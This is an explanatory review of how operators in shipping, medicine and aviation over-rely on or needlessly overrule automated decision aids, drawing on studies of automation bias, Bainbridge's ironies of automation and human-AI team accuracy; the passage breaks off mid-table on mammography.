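# How Deferring to AI Tools Delays Human Decisions and Leaves Operators Uninformed in Safety-Critical Work

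## Operators, decision aids and the two hazards

In safety-critical work, people defer to an automated tool when they let its output, or lack of output, settle a question they would otherwise have judged themselves. Ships' officers, pilots and physicians do this routinely, often with good results. Research on what can go wrong predates present-day AI, and much of it concerns autopilots, alarms and the automatic control of industrial plants. Newer studies examine similar questions in tools built on machine learning. The two most important failures are that the operator, the person responsible for the task, may reach the right decision too late for it to help, or may not know something on which the decision depends.

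### Tools that advise and tools that act

A decision aid recommends, ranks or flags, and leaves the decision to the operator. An autopilot also acts on the decision, moving the controls without further approval once the pilot has set a heading and an altitude. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A decision aid can help with any of these except the last.

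They also list ten levels of automation. At level one the human does everything. At level five the computer carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level ten it acts and ignores the human. Engineers often reduce this scale to three positions. A human *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. A human *on the loop* watches a system that acts by itself and may step in. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody supervises it. "Out of the loop" also describes an operator who is supposed to be supervising but has lost track of events. Such an operator may have full authority to intervene but not know there is a reason to.

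A decision aid that flags dangerous cases also classifies all the others as safe, and nobody approves those case by case. Its operator is therefore less in the loop than it seems, even though in principle every decision aid leaves the action to a person.

### A bridge, a hospital and a cockpit

The officer of the watch, who has charge of a ship's navigation for a few hours at a time, may have a collision-avoidance display that calculates when and how closely each nearby vessel will pass and suggests a change of course or speed. These calculations commonly assume that the other vessels will hold their course and speed, which they may not.

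Jirak and colleagues, in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), surveyed 66 maritime professionals and students about an assistant of this kind. Each respondent played a ship's master who reached the bridge with a close encounter already developing, because the watch officer had called late. Respondents first said what they would do from the ordinary displays, then saw the scene again with the assistant's decision added. The typical respondent disagreed that the assistant had changed their intention. This is weak evidence against over-reliance, because the researchers did not test a case where the assistant was wrong, and nobody was steering a real ship. Respondents listed better situational awareness and time saved for deeper analysis as advantages, but one feared that the watch officer "would stop thinking by himself".

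A physician may use a model that estimates the probability of a disease or proposes a diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in January 2026 on which of these programs it will regulate as medical devices. To stay outside the rules, a program must inform clinicians without replacing or directing their judgement, and must let them review the basis of each recommendation. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the review condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, even if the inputs and calculations were identical, because the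 physician would be unlikely to have time to review the prediction and disagree with it.

The pilot works with both sorts of tool. The autopilot flies the aircraft, and a diversion adviser helps choose another airport when a technical failure, a medical emergency or bad weather rules out the planned destination. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a diversion adviser and studied it with 32 professional pilots. In one version, the pilot selects the type of emergency. The system then ranks the surrounding airports against criteria such as the fuel left on arrival, recommends up to three, and highlights any criterion that an airport barely meets or fails. Pilots can edit the criteria. The study grew out of a worry that ready-made answers invite people to reason backwards, from the proposed airport to the facts that would support it.

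### Delay and ignorance

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method of safety analysis that treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, human or machine, issues commands to some process and receives information back. The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it when it is needed;
- the controller gives it in circumstances where it does harm;
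- the controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brake, which can come on too long after touchdown, but the handbook applies the same list to flight crews.

Delay is the "too late" entry on that list, restricted to human decisions. It means that a person makes a correct decision too late for it to help. Suppose that harm will occur at time *H* and that the remedy needs a time *r* to take effect. The last useful moment is then *H* − *r*, and a correct decision at time *d* is delayed if *d* > *H* − *r*. A decision can be slow without being delayed, as when an officer has five minutes to decide and takes two. Delay therefore depends on the time budget, which is the time left compared with the time the operator needs. In medicine the cut-off is often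 blurred because a treatment can lose its value gradually, which makes delay a matter of degree.

Ignorance means that the operator lacks knowledge needed for the decision, or has it available and disregards it. The second case goes beyond the everyday meaning of the word, but a warning that an officer reads and sets aside protects the ship no better than one that never appears. The definition follows the handbook, which groups the same cases together. A controller acts on a model of the process, and that model can be faulty because information was wrong, came late, never came or did not exist, or because the controller misread or ignored correct information.

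An operator may be uninformed about the outside world (researchers call this lost situation awareness), the current state of the system, or the limits of the tool. One cause is complacency, which means checking a usually reliable system less often than the risk warrants.

Delay is a fault in the operator's action, while ignorance is a fault in the knowledge behind it. The handbook says to keep unsafe actions separate from their causes. This is sensible because a single cause can produce several kinds of unsafe action, any of which may also have other causes. The handbook is less helpful in explaining why a competent person would disregard what is on the screen. In *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues judge STPA weak on these cognitive and organisational causes, and pair it with a classification of human error that ranges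 from company-level influences to unsafe acts.

An invented case shows how the two hazards connect. A cargo ship is under way at night with a collision-avoidance display that shows only vessels broadcasting their position by transponder. A fishing boat with its transponder off is two nautical miles ahead. The vessels are closing at 20 knots, which leaves six minutes, and the cargo ship needs three of those to turn clear. The officer notices a faint light, glances at the display, sees no conflict marked, and assumes the light is a vessel the display has already cleared. Four minutes after first seeing the light, the officer recognizes the boat and orders a hard turn, which is the right order but comes one minute too late. The officer lost that time by not knowing a limit of the tool. The diagnosis would be the same if a note about transponders had been on the screen all along, because the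 officer could have used that information but didn't.

Delay can also occur without ignorance. Suppose the officer recognises the boat at once and knows that the display does not plot it and that only three minutes remain to give the order. Standing orders require any large turn to be simulated on the display first, but entering the boat by hand takes four minutes, so an officer who follows them will give the order too late. An officer can also be uninformed without being slow. Suppose the display recommends a turn to clear a tanker, and the officer complies within ten seconds, turning straight towards the fishing boat, which nobody has noticed. The decision is wrong, although it may do no harm if the fishing boat happens to move out of the way.

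### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how good automation can create both hazards. It covers automatic control in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Hollnagel and Dekker's *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024) explains "irony" in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it.

The argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting this work. Broadly, they must monitor the automation and take over when it fails. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong with the process, so it requires more skill than normal operation, but operators no longer get the routine practice that maintained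 their skill. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After long enough spent only monitoring, an experienced operator may come to control the process like an inexperienced one, and will then struggle to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy correction.

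Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people best recall what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators, she notes, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator called in suddenly doesn't have that time, and can either act at once on minimum information (ignorance, as defined above) or stop to check and think while the process runs on (delay).

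Bainbridge sees problems with monitoring too. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

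This argument applies to AI almost unchanged in the case of the autopilot, but less well in the case of a physician with a diagnostic model, who still examines patients and makes each decision. In a brief passage relevant to decision aids, Bainbridge states that operators who follow advice get no practice in thinking, and react more slowly and in a less integrated way than those who generate the sequence of actions themselves. She cites no experiment for this, so it is best read as a prediction.

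She also reports evidence that automation can help operators. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots using autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot had freed them to think. So automation does not always weaken operators' judgement, and its effect seems to depend a good deal on workload.

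### Misses and false alarms

An operator who cannot check every output can at least know how often the tool makes each kind of error. A *miss* is a real danger or disease that the tool fails to flag. A *false alarm* is a flag raised when there is no danger or disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. The invented numbers below describe a diagnostic model used on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease.

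| | Model flags the patient | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 45 correct flags | 5 misses | 50 |
| Disease absent | 95 false alarms | 855 correct non-flags | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%, and specificity is 855/950, also 90%. Yet only 45 of the 140 flags are right, about one in three, and a physician who obeyed every flag would treat 95 healthy people. The model is right in 855 of the 860 cases it does not flag, or 99.4%, but 95% of all the patients were healthy to begin with. The five misses are among these unflagged cases, and nothing prompts the physician to look for them. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over evidence that contradicts it, can do harm in both flagged and unflagged cases.

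Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the tool's threshold for raising a flag. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 98% and cut specificity to 80%, the model would miss one patient instead of five, but false alarms would double to 190. This trade is sometimes worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that guides pathologists to regions of an image that may contain tumour, with its threshold set for sensitivity rather than overall accuracy. A pathologist who finds nothing in those regions can then be fairly sure the rest of the image is clear.

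How far a physician should trust a flag depends on how common the disease is, as well as on the model's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the original model is used in a clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 are ill. With sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, it produces 9 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so only one flag in twelve is correct. A physician who knows both percentages but doesn't know that the disease is rarer in this clinic still lacks information needed for the decision.

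## When deferring to a tool is the right choice

An operator who overrules a decision aid whenever its advice looks wrong may correct some of its errors, but may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Deferring to the aid every time is the right choice when those mistaken overrulings would do more harm than the corrections would do good.

### What the operator adds

Let *p* be the tool's accuracy, *u* the chance that the operator overturns correct advice, and *d* the chance that the operator corrects wrong advice. The final decision is right if the tool was right and the operator left its advice alone, or if the tool was wrong and the operator fixed it. Team accuracy is therefore

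*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

The tool alone would score *p*, so oversight raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*d* exceeds *pu*.

Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases and the operator corrects 40% of its errors. Over 1,000 cases, the operator fixes 40 of the tool's 100 errors. If the operator also overturns 5% of the correct advice, that adds 45 errors and team accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than the tool alone. If the operator overturns only 2%, that adds 18 errors and team accuracy is 92.2%. The team only matches the tool when the operator overturns about 4.4% of the correct advice. If the tool is 99% accurate and the operator still corrects 40% of its errors, this break-even rate falls to about one correct output in 250.

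Where law or practice requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is between an assisted operator and an unaided one, not with the tool alone. If the unaided operator would be right 80% of the time, both teams in the example are a large improvement. Apparent disagreements between studies about whether AI helps often come from differences in what they compared.

Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In the formula, this corresponds to a low *u* and a high *d*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) uses the term *disuse* for failures that result from under-reliance.

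How often people follow a tool is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that any given rate of following can produce a range of accuracies. In a yes-or-no task, an operator who overrules a 90% accurate tool one time in ten could be right every time, by rejecting only the wrong outputs, or 80% of the time, by rejecting only correct ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures reliance only where the person's own judgement differs from the tool's. When the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the tool.

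Experiments have measured *u* and *d*. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 online participants assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overturned 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. In every 100 decisions, they corrected about 10 errors and introduced about 21, so they were right 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always agreed with the AI. Participants who also saw the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, were five percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the overall recommendation. They did better because they agreed with the AI more often, even though they rejected less of its wrong advice (35% against 44%).

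Physicians scored higher, but they too were less accurate than their tool. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, first unaided and then with a language model's answer and its sources on screen. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time. The published counts imply that the model alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians' final answers were wrong in about 10% of the cases where the model was right, and correct in 34% of the cases where it was wrong.

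### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The formula counts all errors equally, though they rarely matter equally. The diagnostic model described earlier, for example, makes 5 misses and 95 false alarms. Two hypothetical physicians review its output, and each corrects 40 of its 100 errors.

The dismissive physician cancels 40 false alarms but rejects 18 correct flags. The cautious physician finds two of the five missed patients and cancels 38 false alarms, but treats 45 healthy patients whom the model had not flagged. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms.

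| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm (one false alarm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 95 | 0.900 | 345 |
| With the dismissive physician | 23 | 55 | 0.922 | 1,205 |
| With the cautious physician | 3 | 102 | 0.895 | 252 |

The dismissive physician more than triples the harm despite improving accuracy, while the cautious physician reduces the harm but lowers accuracy. The figure of 50 is arbitrary, but the cautious physician's review helps patients whenever a miss does more harm than 3.5 false alarms. The dismissive physician's review helps only when a miss does less harm than about 2.2 false alarms. Between those values, patients are better off if neither physician intervenes.

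### The argument for deferring

People often argue that a tool is more accurate than the operator, so the operator should defer. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. In tests, the tool was right more often than operators working alone.
2. The case at hand resembles the test cases.
3. The operator knows nothing relevant about the case that the tool lacks.
4. The operator cannot pick out the tool's mistakes well enough to do more good than harm.

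The first premise is often true, but it doesn't justify deferring by itself. An operator who is right 80% of the time alone can still improve the results of a 90% accurate tool, as in the example with *u* = 0.02.

Even within the test data, an average can hide large differences between cases. For the diagnostic model, *p* is only 0.32 among flagged patients but 0.994 among the rest, so the formula gives very different results for the two groups. For flagged patients, a physician who corrects 40% of the false alarms improves accuracy unless they also dismiss more than 84% of the correct flags. For unflagged patients, a physician with the same *d* can overturn only about one correct non-flag in 430 without lowering accuracy. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the physician should scrutinise the flags and mostly defer to the model on unflagged patients. If misses are much more harmful,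 more checking of unflagged patients would be justified too.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Using the records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that the tool's recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the clinicians' actual decisions. This advantage disappeared in two groups for whom a physician would most want advice: patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, and patients whose viable treatments varied widely. In both groups, the estimates favoured the clinicians' decisions, but not conclusively.

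The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the rate would have been 31.8%. The rate for physicians without advice was 47.1%, and the study could not establish that the advice had improved on this. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment, such as a somewhat different dose, which was frequently a good choice. The formula leaves out such adjustments if it treats every decision as either following or overruling the advice.

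Conditions can also differ altogether from those in the test data. A hospital may adopt a model that was tested on different patients or equipment, and a ship may enter waters where small boats carry no transponders. The clinic with fewer ill patients was a mild example, since a smaller share of the model's flags were correct there. Operators have much less reason to defer to a tool when its accuracy was measured elsewhere, although their own judgement may be no better suited to the new conditions.

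In the standard example of information that only the human has, a statistical formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. The observer should overrule the formula, because a broken leg is too rare for the formula to include. The officer who sees a light where the display shows no vessel is in a similar position. But people see such exceptions too often. CogSci Summaries, in its notes on a 1989 article by the psychologists Dawes, Faust and Meehl, quotes their finding that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Private information raises *d* when it is relevant to the case, but raises *u* when the operator only thinks it is.

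An operator's ability to spot the tool's mistakes depends partly on whether the two make the same ones. In the mathematical model in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), the correlation between human and machine errors sets a threshold for a team to beat both its members. The evidence on how much human and machine errors overlap is mixed. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which people and AI made systematically different errors, so pooling their answers cancelled some of them out.

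*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found more overlap between human and AI errors in ten datasets covering tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who had not seen its answer also disagreed with it only 47% of the time. Shared errors weaken the case for oversight, because the human will miss much of what the tool misses. They also mean that when an operator independently reaches the same answer as the tool, the match is weaker evidence than it seems that the answer is right.

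So the argument for deferring is sound when the case is of a familiar kind, the tool has tested well on that kind, and the operator has no extra information and a poor record of overruling the tool. Operators can seldom check all of this when they have to decide, and few know their own *u* and *d*.

### Evidence that decision aids help

There is also experimental evidence for using these tools. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, assigned at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Physicians submitted up to three diagnoses for each consultation. After adjustment for differences between physicians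 and cases, their lists included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Their first choice was correct in 57.0% of assisted consultations and 47.8% of unassisted ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study probably overstates the assistant's benefit in ordinary practice, because the unassisted physicians could not consult guidelines, search engines or colleagues, and the researchers deliberately picked hard cases. The affiliations listed on the paper include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. Assisted consultations took 10.7% longer, or about 35 seconds.

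The study also looked for over-reliance. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations. In unassisted consultations, physicians made the same mistake as the tool 38.8% of the time without seeing its suggestion. The 17-point gap is worrying but inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a small reduction to an increase of 37 points. Trials with planted errors are better suited to settling whether the assistant causes over-reliance.

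The assistant seemed to help more on harder cases. It added 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases, but physicians did 7.7 points worse with it in the easiest quarter. This fits the formula, because a physician who is nearly always right has little to gain from the assistant and something to lose. But the researchers ranked difficulty by how the unassisted physicians had performed, so a case could count as easy partly because those physicians had been lucky, which exaggerates the contrast.

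In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial, clinicians who received an AI's opinion before forming their own scored 9.9 percentage points higher than a comparison group that could use conventional resources. Those who received it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher than the comparison group. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* pooled 20 sets of results and found that AI assistance raised sensitivity by 13 points and specificity by 2, so physicians found more fractures without raising more false alarms.

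Physicians will also change their minds when a tool disagrees with them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The patient was a white man for half of them and a Black woman for the rest. Physicians answered four questions and could revise each answer after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. Much of the gain came from one question, on where to send the patient, which only 12% had initially answered correctly.

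The study used only one case. Every physician received the advice, so the study cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of a second look. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. They also report that later versions of the system sometimes gave different advice on the same case, recommending a stress test within days instead of the emergency department. A physician who trusted the earlier version would have had no obvious reason to notice the change.

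### Better than the human, worse than the tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which uses standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When the AI alone was better than the human alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. When the human alone was better, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46.

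Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one set of experiments, in both of which the AI was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to defer. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since *p* was the same in both tasks, the difference must come from *u* and *d*. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool. This seems plausible, although their data are not a direct test of it.

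Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI, which AI agents keep up to date by finding new papers and extracting their results. The October 2026 version (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. People also checked only a small sample of the agents' work. Still, it is striking that the same pattern appeared even though the studies and technology were almost entirely different. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments may explain this correlation.

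Human-AI teams fall short on average, but not in every case. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. On questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself, people still did better with its help than without it, so they were not just copying its answers. The meta-analyses are best read as a warning against assuming that a human check adds accuracy, but they cannot show whether it does for a particular tool and group of operators.

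### Needless overruling

Much of the shortfall comes from disuse, where people reject correct advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right 77% of the time, and people disagreed with it in about a third of cases. They mostly stuck to their first opinion whatever the AI advised. In these disagreements, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, people lost about 14 out of every 100 cases by rejecting good advice and saved about 10 by rejecting bad advice.

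Specialists show some of the same inertia. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors after seeing an AI's advice. But for all the senior physicians, corrections outweighed switches from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

At sea, a needless intervention can create a new danger. In a Norwegian experiment on a full-size bridge simulator, seven deck officers each supervised a self-navigating container ship through eight traffic situations, for a total of 56 runs. Madsen et al., who appear to describe the same experiment, identify the seven as senior-year students with at least two years at sea. The ship called the officer to the bridge and displayed a proposed manoeuvre as a dotted line on a chart. The officer had one to two minutes to judge it before the ship acted, and could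 take control at any point. The experimenters had drawn the manoeuvres, some deliberately poor, and independent experts had judged which ones warranted intervention. The study therefore tests how well officers judge proposals and does not measure how good a real navigation AI would be.

One officer took control in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. The first never missed a necessary intervention, but mostly because they nearly always intervened. In one situation, all seven officers rightly took over. In another, five took over although the experts saw no need, and two of those five steered the ship dangerously close to another vessel. Interviews afterwards showed that these two hadn't noticed the danger and believed they had understood the situation well.

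Officers who felt they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than the others. The experiment tested only seven people, all new to the system, in situations chosen for their difficulty, so it cannot establish how often trained crews would make such mistakes. It does suggest that some disuse has little to do with distrust. Several officers who needlessly took over said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible, and the system gave them no way to approve its plan early.

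## Following advice that is wrong

Operators who seldom overrule a tool needlessly can still accept bad advice when they have the evidence to reject it. The automation bias described earlier produces two kinds of error, and the diagnostic model that flagged 95 healthy patients and missed five ill ones could lead to both. A physician who treats one of the 95 makes a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong automated advice. A physician who sends home one of the five makes an *omission error*, which means failing to act because the tool gave no prompt.

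Neither error alone proves bias. Sometimes the operator had no evidence against the advice, and sometimes the operator would have made the same mistake without the tool, as unassisted physicians often did in the Madrid consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues studied. A convincing experiment therefore has to give people evidence against the advice and compare them with others who work without the tool. Many of the best-known experiments do only one of these.

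### Why a competent person might follow it

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a decision aid ranks a heart attack first. In fact he has a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The anti-clotting drugs that physicians give for a heart attack could kill him.

The suggestion may anchor the physician's search for evidence. The physician orders a blood test for heart damage, which comes back positive because an aortic tear can also cause a positive result. The physician doesn't think to compare the blood pressure in the two arms, where a difference would have pointed to the tear. The physician has found support for the tool's answer, but only because that answer determined where to look.

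Checking also takes effort. A scan would show whether the advice is right, but it takes time and other patients are waiting. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people follow the cue instead of looking for the information themselves. If so, people should defer more when checking is harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do.

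A physician who does check the tool's advice may still trust it over the evidence against it. For example, a physician might find that a patient's blood pressure differs between the arms but blame a poor measurement, because the software draws on far more cases than any one doctor has treated.

Finally, physicians may feel that they share responsibility with the tool for catching dangerous cases, and so feel less need to look for them. Psychologists have long known that people often try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments, cites a study in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

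These explanations suggest different remedies. Displaying the contrary evidence more prominently should help if people follow bad advice because they never see that evidence, but it may change little if they see it and discount it.

### Flight simulators and control rooms

Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed to do its job or gave a false indication, and the pilots made both kinds of error. When they later described how they had reached their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there.

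These false memories fit the idea that advice shapes how people take in evidence, although the pilots may equally have filled in the missing cues afterwards. Either way, interviewing the crew can mislead accident investigators, because a pilot can sincerely report having confirmed a warning when nothing else on the flight deck supported it.

The pilots all had automation, so the study could not show how many of the same events they would have missed without it. Skitka and colleagues tested this with 80 students and a much simpler task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the right button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told them that the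 aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only a small minority of them followed none of the wrong instructions.

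Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the difference as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. The full results are less one-sided. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The figures for the 12 failures were calculated by subtraction from Skitka's totals.

| | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave correct instructions | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
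| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped overall, adding about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and losing about six on the 12 where it failed. The average loss per failure was roughly four times the average gain per correct instruction. If students had behaved the same way whatever the failure rate, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. A designer who saw only the total would see a five-point improvement and miss the extra errors students made when the aid failed.

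The aid was right 94% of the time both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but students estimated about 81% and 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the link was stronger for commission errors. The shared-responsibility explanation predicts this, but students who had noticed their own errors might also have cited off-loading as an excuse.

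A second experiment tested responsibility more directly by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons while a "co-pilot" helped to monitor the screen. The pairs were not measurably better at catching the aid's failures. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, so distraction may explain this result as well as shared responsibility does. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not help either. Across the whole experiment, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand made fewer commission errors than those with ordinary training (2.59 against 3.84), but no fewer omission errors.

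Skitka then asked whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it and discount it. In a written problem, seventy students imagined flying an aircraft that shakes after a loud bang. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The researchers told the students how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and the students chose which engine to shut down. Across 18 versions of the problem, they generally went with the more reliable source, and on average they had no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check. The evidence is suggestive, but few real displays give the odds that each instrument is right, so operators usually have to judge reliability themselves.

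Later experiments could record whether people checked the advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid displayed a diagnosis. Participants could usually verify it by opening two to four readings. Each reading took one mouse click to open and stayed visible for ten seconds. In two earlier studies of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of the participants who did open them all made the error.

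Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that people make commission errors in three ways. Some check too little, some find contradictory information but discount it, and some open the right reading without taking in what it shows. Auditors would have trouble detecting the third kind, because a log of the operator's clicks would show a complete check.

The form of the advice may matter too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots facing ice buildup on the wings or tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Correct advice from either aid improved pilots' decisions, but wrong advice made them worse than having no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action. In the life-support simulation, however, automation bias appeared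 whether the aid only gave a diagnosis or carried out the whole repair once the operator agreed. These findings don't establish that an aid is safe because it only gives a diagnosis.

### Radiologists and physicians

All these experiments used older automation or simple simulated aids. The same question arises with image-reading AI, where the contrary evidence is harder to read than a gauge. Radiologists assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine what happens to the patient next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on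 Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the size of each group.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
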